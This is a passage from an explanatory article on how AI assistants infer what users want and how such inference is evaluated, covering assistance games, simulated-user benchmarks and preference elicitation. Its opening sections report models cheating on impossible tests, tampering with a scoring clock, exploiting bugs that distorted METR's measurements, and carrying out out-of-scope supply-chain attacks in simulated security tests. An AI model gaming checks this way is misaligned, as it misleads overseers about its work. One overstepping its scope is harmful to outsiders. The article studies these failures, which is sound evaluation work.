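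The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain the problem, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to their scores on the original tasks, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed its effect on cheating.

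Part of the effect may come from ambiguity. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so they had to disobey one of the two instructions. Someone who wanted working software would want to hear about the contradiction, but the prompt didn't mention reporting it. The strictest prompt removed the ambiguity by stating the intention.

Agents also cheated less when they had an acceptable way to give up. They could normally submit code up to ten times, and after each failed attempt they saw which tests had failed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person instead, GPT-5's cheating on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents worse at the original tasks.

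### Knowing what the user wanted and doing something else

A system can break an instruction because it misunderstood the user or because it understood and did something else. To tell these apart, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the reasoning that models write while they work. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models it studied knew that users did not intend them to exploit the scoring and did it anyway. Zhong and colleagues mention a case in which o3 tampered with the clock function that a scoring program used.

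These systems did not act on what they knew users wanted, which weakens the argument that checking facts is the real bottleneck in oversight.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined sometimes went outside the scope or rules of security tests. When researchers asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Many didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. AISI suggests that some may have misunderstood the rules. Clearer instructions might help a model that has misread a limit, but one that knows the limit and ignores it probably needs different training.

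Code can also pass every test without any cheating and still not be what the user needed. METR had an AI agent attempt a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

In June 2026, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made one of METR's main measurements, the 50% time horizon, almost impossible to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it treated runs in which the model exploited a bug or used a forbidden strategy.

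| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. As METR (2026) had explained in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so the estimate for a capable model depends heavily on a few results. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

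A scoring program that checked only whether the model passed would have produced the highest figure. METR had to identify the runs in which the model hadn't solved the task as intended to get the lowest. Even the lowest figure could understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

### Limits that somebody wrote down

Researchers can also test whether a system stays within the limits of its task when its goal gives it a reason to go further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports results from simulated security tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it had fewer tests.

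In its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour from Astra as from Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may respect limits in ordinary programming work and ignore them in a security test. A rate from one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Such tests can still affect what a company releases. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped Astra partly because it didn't stay within its authorised scope reliably enough.

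AI agents overstep a limit much less often when their instructions state it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use. The coding agents that deleted files during a tidy-up showed the same pattern.

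Even in the runs with an unstated limit, researchers had to know the limit in advance. They could count the attacks because almost nobody running a security test would want a system to attack outsiders. Zhong and colleagues could count cheating because they had told the agents that the specification came first. These tests can show whether a system violates an intention the experimenter already knows, but not whether it would discover one that nobody had identified.

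AISI raises a similar difficulty about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that past incidents are a useful guide to what to test, but that how to spot failures no earlier model has shown is still an open technical question.

The director's wish to keep the branch closure off the agenda is even harder to test for, because another director might want it announced there. A system could follow every written rule, never tamper with a test and still reveal the closure. To avoid that, it would need evidence about this director, such as her answer to a question. *ImpossibleBench* ends the run when an agent flags a task for a person, so the agent gets no answer.

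## Assistance games: finding out a hidden goal by acting

An assistant can learn what a person wants from the person's actions as well as their words. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as a two-player game. A human and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

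### A reward that both players share

In each round, the human and the robot see the state of the world, s, and choose actions a_H and a_R. They then receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

As before, θ is what the human wants. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and has to work out the actual one from the human's actions. The robot shares the human's reward, but this doesn't mean it copies the human's desires. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

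Earlier methods for inferring goals from behaviour assumed that people act as if they were alone. In an assistance game, people have a reason to teach the robot what they want. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects her to act as if alone would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

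### Acting now or asking first

In an invented example, the finance director says "Shorten this report for me", and her assistant considers two equally likely goals. She may want a one-page summary, or she may want only the repetition removed. The assistant then sees her delete the background section. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted one page, and 0.3 if she wanted only the repetition removed. By Bayes' rule,

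P(one page | deletion) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The version she wants is worth 10 to her, and the other nothing. A question subtracts 1 for her time and trouble, and correcting a wrong draft subtracts 2.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Writes one page, with no chance of correction | 0.73 × 10 ≈ 7.3 |
| Asks, then writes what she wants | 10 − 1 = 9 |
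| Writes one page, and she corrects it if it is wrong | 10 − 0.27 × 2 ≈ 9.5 |

If the director can't correct the draft, the assistant should ask questions until it is more than 90% sure what she wants. Two more pieces of evidence as strong as the deletion would raise the probability to 95%, so another question would waste her time. If she can easily correct a draft, the assistant should write one straight away, although this assumes she notices when the draft is wrong.

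*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this calculation for requests in ordinary language. A language model proposes possible intentions and simulates how the user would answer a question. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. On a household planning task, it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at deciding when to ask and when to act, and they asked for clarification less often when they reasoned for longer.

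### Using words and actions together

People often leave out part of an instruction because their actions make it obvious. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives. The person doesn't say how many, but a helper can infer from the plates that they need three of each.

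Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and mentions some of the assistant's. For each possible goal, it works out how likely a fairly sensible person would be to take the actions it has seen, and a language model estimates how likely the person's words would be. The researchers tested the assistant on 30 puzzles, in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 simulated household problems.

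| Evidence the assistant used | Average probability it gave the true goal: puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

No assistant could have scored 1, because some problems leave the goal uncertain. On the puzzles, 100 people who saw the same evidence averaged 0.67, and GPT-4V, a model from 2023, averaged 0.29.

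The assistant could also help without knowing the goal. In one puzzle, the player asked it to unlock a red door, and there were two red doors. It chose the one that led to both gems the player might want. However, it could not ask questions, and it had to consider every possible goal in turn, which becomes impractical when there are many.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested a much larger assistance game, based on the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a human build a house from a blueprint that only the human can see. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The blueprints come from houses that people had built in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some out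 of training to use in the tests.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant then simulates possible sequences of moves and chooses a promising one, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does in chess.

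This training requires a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They compared eight human models:

- Two models that learned only to earn points predicted people's moves badly and built far too fast. One finished 96% of a house in five minutes, when people finished 42%.
- Three models that imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated.
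- Three models combined imitation with planning. The one that the researchers chose finished 44% in five minutes.

Assistants trained with the first kind of human model helped least when the researchers paired them with other human models. Training with a simulated human who is too rational therefore prepares an assistant poorly for helping real people.

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two methods modelled on how developers train current assistants. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The second method, supervised fine-tuning, further trained this assistant to copy the experienced helper. The table gives results with the chosen human model.

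| Assistant | House completed | Human's building moves | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and they didn't know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

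The comparison is less informative about training methods in general. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated human for as long as the researchers chose. The researchers also left out RLHF, because a rater would struggle to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

### What a hidden goal adds to a test

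In the Minecraft game, the right block depends on a blueprint that changes each session, so there is no fixed answer key. The human's moves are evidence about the blueprint. An assistant can dig a foundation using only general knowledge of houses, but it needs to know about the particular house to decorate it.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' checks suggests that AssistanceZero did use this evidence. A version without memory of earlier moves made no net contribution to the house, while the full version built about 25% of it. But memory could also help in other ways, such as letting the assistant keep track of its own mistakes. A more direct check would be to hide the human's moves from the assistant and see how much of the benefit disappeared.

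The game scores how much the assistant helps, so a partly correct guess can still earn points. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) instead scores the guess itself. A robot might know that a person wants block 5 on block 1, but not that they also want block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in hand. A language model's answer is correct only if it names every goal and adds no others. This tests inference more clearly, but a model that names every goal could still help poorly, and one that is unsure of the goals could still help well.

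Researchers can score either kind of test automatically because they set the goal themselves. The Minecraft players did not choose their houses, so the results show that an assistant can discover an assigned goal, but not whether the players liked the houses.

### Goals that nobody listed

If the assistant starts by giving a goal zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' rule. Even 10^400 goals leave out much of what a player might want, because each one is an arrangement of blocks. For example, a player might want to build the roof herself because she enjoys it, but the game would still reward the assistant for building it first.

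Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid a fixed list by having a language model propose new intentions as the conversation goes on. This helps only if the model proposes the right one. If it never proposes that the director wants to keep the branch closure quiet, it will assign no value to asking her about that.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether they have one. For example, the director may have no view about the footnotes.

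### A wrong model of the person

Suppose the assistant has its two probabilities the wrong way round. The director actually deletes background sections often when she is removing repetition, because they repeat the introduction, and rarely when she wants one page. The deletion then makes the assistant more confident of the wrong goal, that she wants one page. After three equally misleading pieces of evidence, it is 95% sure and stops asking, just when a question would be most useful.

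More data of the same kind would make this worse, and behaviour alone can't settle which model of a person is right. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to infer people's goals without labels for the true goals, by rewarding it for proposing goals that would make a person's actions likely. But a planner or another language model still has to estimate how likely each action is for someone with a given goal, and the trained model could learn any mistakes in those estimates.

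A wrong model can also prevent people from correcting the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot building one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. For shape A, the only sensible next move is to put a block at the side. For shape B, a block at the side or on top would be equally good. The robot assumes that the human ignores its presence, so it expects a side move with probability 1 for A and ½ for B. If it starts with probability b on A, a side move raises this to

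b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.25, the probability of A comes out at 0.4, so B is still more likely and the robot builds it. A block on top would rule out A. So whenever b is below one-third, a human who wants A has no move that will stop the robot from building B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that expects the human to choose informative moves. Someone who wanted B would put a block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the human wants A. The human can then correct the robot no matter what it believed at the start.

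Simulated people can be too helpful as well as too rational. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that an agent learned to keep asking vague questions because its simulated user revealed more of the hidden goal in each answer.

### Goals that change during the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep θ the same throughout the game, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets it change from round to round. The paper gives efficient methods that let the human and the assistant eventually earn, on average, at least 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

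These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. The director's preferences often would, since she might decide to keep the methods section only after seeing a draft without it. Their assistant also observes the reward after every round, which is more feedback than the director is likely to give.

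In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, players had to keep to the blueprint. If a player saw the half-built house and decided she preferred a flat roof, the game would deduct points for each block the assistant placed to suit her. Scoring the house against whatever she wanted at the end would fix this problem, but it would also reward an assistant for talking her into the roof that was easiest to build.

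## Conversations with simulated users who have planted intentions

In the Minecraft game, the hidden goal is a blueprint. An experimenter can also write a goal in ordinary language and give it to a language model that plays the user. The system under test never sees this planted intention, so it has to find out what the user wants by talking to them. Most tests of this kind follow four steps:

1. The experimenter writes a goal and decides which details the user will hold back at first.
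2. A language model receives the goal and plays the user, opening with an incomplete request.
3. The system under test talks to the simulated user and carries out the task.
4. A program or another model compares the result with the hidden goal.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the usual setup for customer service tasks. Each task has a description of the user's situation, a starting database and the behaviour the experimenter expects. A written policy limits what the system may do.

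### One planted intention, four assistants

In an invented example, the experimenter tells a language model to play a finance director who wants a report cut to one page for Thursday's board meeting. The short version must keep the cost table but leave out the planned branch closure, because staff can read the board papers. The model has to open with "Shorten this report for me" and reveal each of these details only when the assistant asks about it.

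One assistant asks how long the summary should be, and then whether anything must be included or left out. The simulated director answers both questions. The assistant writes the summary, and a program checks its length, looks for the table and searches for any mention of the closure. The summary passes only if all three checks succeed. Three other assistants get the same request.

| Assistant | Questions asked | Details learned | Details the summary respects | Result |
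|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (mentions the closure) | Fail |
| B | Two | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 (forgets about the closure) | Fail |
| C | Two | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| D | None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3, by luck | Pass |

A has to learn to ask and B has to learn to use the answers, but they look equally bad in the last column. C and D look equally good there, although D succeeded by luck and would fail if another simulated director made the same request and wanted the closure included.

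A single pass mark therefore mixes three abilities: noticing that something is missing, asking a useful question, and acting on the answer.

### Customers with one right outcome

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents as customer-service staff, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she will do whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent has to process the return, change nothing else in the database, and mention both 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

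r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. The score is zero if either condition fails.

Yao and colleagues also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

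C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts gets 75% for one attempt, 15/28 or about 54% for two, and zero for eight. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, but its pass^8 for the shop was below 25%.

An agent can fail these tasks even if it understands the customer perfectly. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In 55% of them, the agent gave wrong information or filled in the wrong details, for example by miscalculating a price. In another 25% it misapplied the shop's rules, and in 19% it completed only part of what the customer had asked for. The score can also be too high, because an agent may pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

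Scores have risen a great deal since then. Sierra, which developed the test, reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older versions. In March 2026 it released a harder version in which agents have to search a company's internal documents. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of those tasks on the first try, and even when agents received the relevant documents directly, the best result was about 40%. Much of the added difficulty comes from finding and applying company rules, so these scores are weak evidence about whether models have become worse at understanding customers. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, which uses the older tasks in spoken conversations, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models.

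*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telephone-support tasks in which the simulated customer can act as well as talk. The customer has a mock phone and can, for example, turn off airplane mode when the agent suggests it. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, and 18 percentage points more when it could operate the phone itself and had no customer to guide, so communication was a large part of the difficulty.

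But the hidden information in these tasks is mostly the state of the phone. Nearly every customer whose mobile data has stopped working wants it to work again, so an agent can do well by diagnosing faults without learning that customers with the same fault might want different things.

### Noticing, asking and acting

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced IN3, an early test meant to measure some of these abilities separately. GPT-4 wrote most of the tasks, and people marked which were vague, what was missing and how much each missing detail mattered. For the request "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the name of the city is essential, while what the user means by "best" matters less. The test set has 108 tasks. Undergraduates played the users in the test, and GPT-4 played them only to produce training conversations.

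A small model that the researchers trained for the purpose correctly judged whether a task was vague 85% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 82% of the time. However, 95 of the 108 tasks were vague, so a model that called everything vague would have scored 88%. These figures don't show that either model could tell a vague request from a clear one. The results for questions are more informative. The trained model asked for 72% of the most important missing details, and GPT-4 asked for 75%. Their summaries then included nearly everything users had told them, while Llama 2's left out more than a third.

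In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the three abilities on 500 bug reports and other requests from real software projects. GPT-4o removed details from each request, and a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had the full version. If the agent asked about something the full version didn't cover, the user replied that it didn't have that information.

To test noticing, the researchers gave agents either the full request or the shortened one, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions.

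| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked although nothing was missing | Did not ask although details were missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Llama responded with a clarifying question almost every time and Qwen never did, so neither did noticeably better than a coin toss. A test with only incomplete requests would have made Llama look excellent. These models are more than a year old, but newer ones could fail in the same two ways. An experimenter needs both complete and incomplete requests to tell the failures apart.

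When the researchers made questions compulsory, every model solved more of the shortened requests. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full requests, and Llama reached 54%. These ratios somewhat overstate how much the questions helped, because an agent can solve some shortened requests without asking anything. Suppose an agent solves 30% of the shortened requests without questions, 40% with questions, and 50% of the full requests. It reaches 80% of its full success rate, but the questions recovered only half of the 20 percentage points it lost when the requests were shortened.

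Asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result. Qwen asked roughly six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but both got about the same amount of new information. Sonnet first looked through the code and then asked about what it couldn't find there. Qwen solved slightly fewer tasks when the user had told it which files to change (52%) than when the user hadn't (55%). The tasks in which it asked about files may have been harder, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw it search for file locations the user had already given it.

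*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same gap between learning something and using it. The simulated user is planning a trip and has preferences about things like flights and hotels, but only hints at them. A user who wants a direct flight might mention having a packed schedule. For each part of the trip, the system gets 1 point for recommending the best option, 0.8 for an acceptable one and 0 for anything else, and the final score is the average.

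| Model | Preferences learned | Score with one recommendation | Preferences learned when it could recommend several | Score with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34% | 0.307 | 42% | 0.612 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 0.329 | 15% | 0.710 |

Claude learned more about the user in both versions but scored lower. When GPT-4o could make several recommendations and keep the score of the best one, its score more than doubled even though it learned less. Qian, Liu and colleagues think models gained mainly by guessing.

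"Preferences learned" is also an imperfect measure of asking, because the simulated user reveals a preference without being asked if the conversation makes no progress for several turns. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, more than half of the preferences it learned were revealed this way.

Tests from 2026 apply the same distinctions to longer tasks. *LHAW* (2026) removes parts of the instructions and separately records when an agent starts critical work before asking, recovers less than half of the missing information, or acts on an assumption without checking it. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), LHAW has 285 incomplete task versions, and models differ widely in how they ask for clarification. Another test, HiL-Bench, penalises both asking too much and failing to ask when help is needed.

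*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* also criticises earlier methods for assuming that information is equally useful at any point in a task. In the director's case, an assistant gains little by learning about the branch closure after sending the summary to the board. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a question can sound sensible without helping. It measures how much each kind of missing information affects success on software tasks and uses the results to train a model to ask better questions.

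### How simulated users differ from people

All these scores depend on the simulated user following its instructions. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations against the instructions given to the simulator, GPT-4.1.

| Setting | Conversations with a simulator error | Conversations where an error made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support | 16% | 6% |

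The simulator's worst errors included requests that contradicted the planted goal. At the error rate for the shop tasks, even a perfect agent would pass only about 88% of them. So when leading models score above 80%, the simulator may cause a large share of the remaining failures. Newer simulators may make fewer mistakes, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* includes corrections to the older tasks.

Telephone support had the lowest error rate, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the mock phone. The simulator could read the phone's status instead of working out from its instructions what the customer would see. This works well for facts about a phone but is harder to apply to preferences, because the simulated director has no device from which to read whether she minds losing the methods section.

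Simulators can also make a task too easy. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, so an agent that would never have asked can still pass. *UserProxyBench* scores the simulated user separately from the agent and finds that the most common simulator failure hardly affects the agent's score. An experimenter who looks only at that score probably wouldn't notice the failure. Simulators may also agree too readily. In one of Yao and colleagues' conversations, the user accepts a lamp without checking whether it has the features in the planted goal.

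The most thorough comparison with people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It compared 31 simulators with 451 people, who played the customers in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and dealt with the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and expressed less genuine uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would object. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

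Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover how users behave, one how often the agent succeeds, and one how users rate the conversation. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, and the researchers cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues that also found better assistants don't make better simulated users.

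A simulator can talk very differently from people and still give a fairly accurate success rate. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. But across tasks of different difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. With GPT-5.1, which had a more human style, the difference was 17.2 points. An experimenter who only needs the success rate might reasonably choose the less lifelike simulator, though it would be a poor guide to how customers react to mistakes.

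The choice of simulator also affects the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test could miss problems that affect some groups more than others.

A simulated user who volunteers everything hides an agent's failure to ask, while one who forgets the goal makes a good agent fail. These errors might offset each other in the total score, but the test would still have misjudged both agents.

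### A want with an answer key

A planted intention is a sentence in a file, so the experimenter can look up what the simulated director wants before the conversation begins, and nothing the assistant does will change it. The test turns a question about what someone wants into a factual question about a script, as the reductionist proposed.

Simulated users avoid the main weakness of a fixed answer key, because the experimenter can plant different intentions behind the same request. UserBench comes close to this design because it combines preferences at random. In τ-bench, each customer has different orders and a different request, so it is harder to tell whether an agent adapted to the person or just solved another problem.

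Planted intentions also make failures easy to interpret. If the simulated director says to leave out the closure and the summary mentions it, the assistant has made a mistake, and experimenters don't have to wonder whether she changed her mind. They can also repeat the conversation hundreds of times, which they could never ask a real director to do.

To get a clear answer key, experimenters have to remove the points on which people are undecided. Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions until only one final database was possible. They specified how the customer wanted to pay, for example, because the simulator might otherwise choose differently each time. A real customer might not care how they pay, or might decide only when the agent asks. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE can't decide anything new, because it has to say that it doesn't have the information when asked about something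 it wasn't told.

For the same reason, the simulated director can't change her mind freely, just as a Minecraft player couldn't depart from the blueprint. If she saw the one-page draft and asked for two pages when her script didn't call for it, Barres and colleagues' annotators would have to record a simulator error. Experimenters can write a change of mind into the script, but then they have decided in advance what she will want next.

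Like a rubric, the script contains only what its writer thought of. A more realistic simulator wouldn't help, because a wish the writer overlooked isn't in the script or the scoring program.

Replacing the simulator with a person solves only part of this problem. The people in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study had preferences of their own about the conversation, and whether a conversation passed τ-bench was largely unrelated to how they rated its quality. But like the simulator, they followed a script. Someone playing a customer who needs to fly from New York to Seattle can say that the agent asked too many questions, but they won't take the trip, so they can't discover at the airport that the agent booked the wrong flight.

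## Testing against the judgement of the person who made the request

Someone who really has to get from New York to Seattle can judge a booking by what they wanted, without a script. Some experiments therefore take the answer key from the participants themselves. They usually have three steps:

1. **Elicit.** The system learns about a person by asking questions or reading what they have written.
2. **Predict.** It predicts how they would decide new cases, or does a task for them.
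3. **Compare.** The person decides the same cases without seeing the predictions, or gives a verdict on the finished work.

For example, a system might interview a finance director for five minutes about how she likes reports shortened, then predict which summary she would choose from each of 20 new pairs. She makes the 20 choices herself, and the score is the share that the system predicted correctly. Her choices are "held out", meaning the system can't see them when it predicts. Because the answer key contains only one person's choices, it doesn't mix the tastes of annotators who disagree, and nobody has to write down in advance what she wants.

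### Predicting a person's own decisions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) followed these steps with 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Depending on their group, participants decided which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes its own questions. GPT-4 interviewed some participants by asking yes-or-no questions, asking open-ended questions, or inventing cases for them to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health. Other participants had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in writing. Everyone then answered yes or no to a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the interview or the description.

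The main score, p(correct), is the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the participant's actual answer. For example, if GPT-4 gave an 80% chance that someone would say they wanted to read an article, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much higher this score was than the score GPT-4 got when it had no information about the person.

Interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in all three subjects, but too few people took part to establish this for the moral questions. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing.

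These gains are modest, and p(correct) may exaggerate them because it rewards overconfidence. If a yes is 70% likely, a system scores 0.58 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. Li and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on whether the system ranks the yes cases above the no cases. The pattern was similar, but the gains were smaller and less certain.

People left things out of their written descriptions. Participants who had described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Another participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. An answer key based on that description would have marked the participant's own decision as wrong.

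Li and colleagues also checked whether being interviewed by GPT-4 changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of yes answers from people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share from people who had written descriptions. They found no sign of a shift, although the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

They also tried replacing the participants with simulated people. The simulations indicated fairly well which methods worked best for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions.

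GATE's participants judged cases that the researchers had chosen, and nothing depended on their answers. They could say that a headline appealed to them, but they didn't read the article to find out whether it was worth their time.

### Requests that people made themselves

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose what to ask. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. The dataset links each person's ratings to a survey in which they described their values and what they wanted from a language model.

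PRISM avoids two weaknesses of ordinary preference labels because the people who made the requests also rated the answers, and they did so on a slider that can distinguish a strong preference from near indifference. Researchers could use a person's survey and early conversations to predict their later ratings, although each person had only about five conversations.

The survey might not help much with this, because the qualities people called important in it were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain the difference. People who asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, also disagreed with one another. In the American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three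 others.

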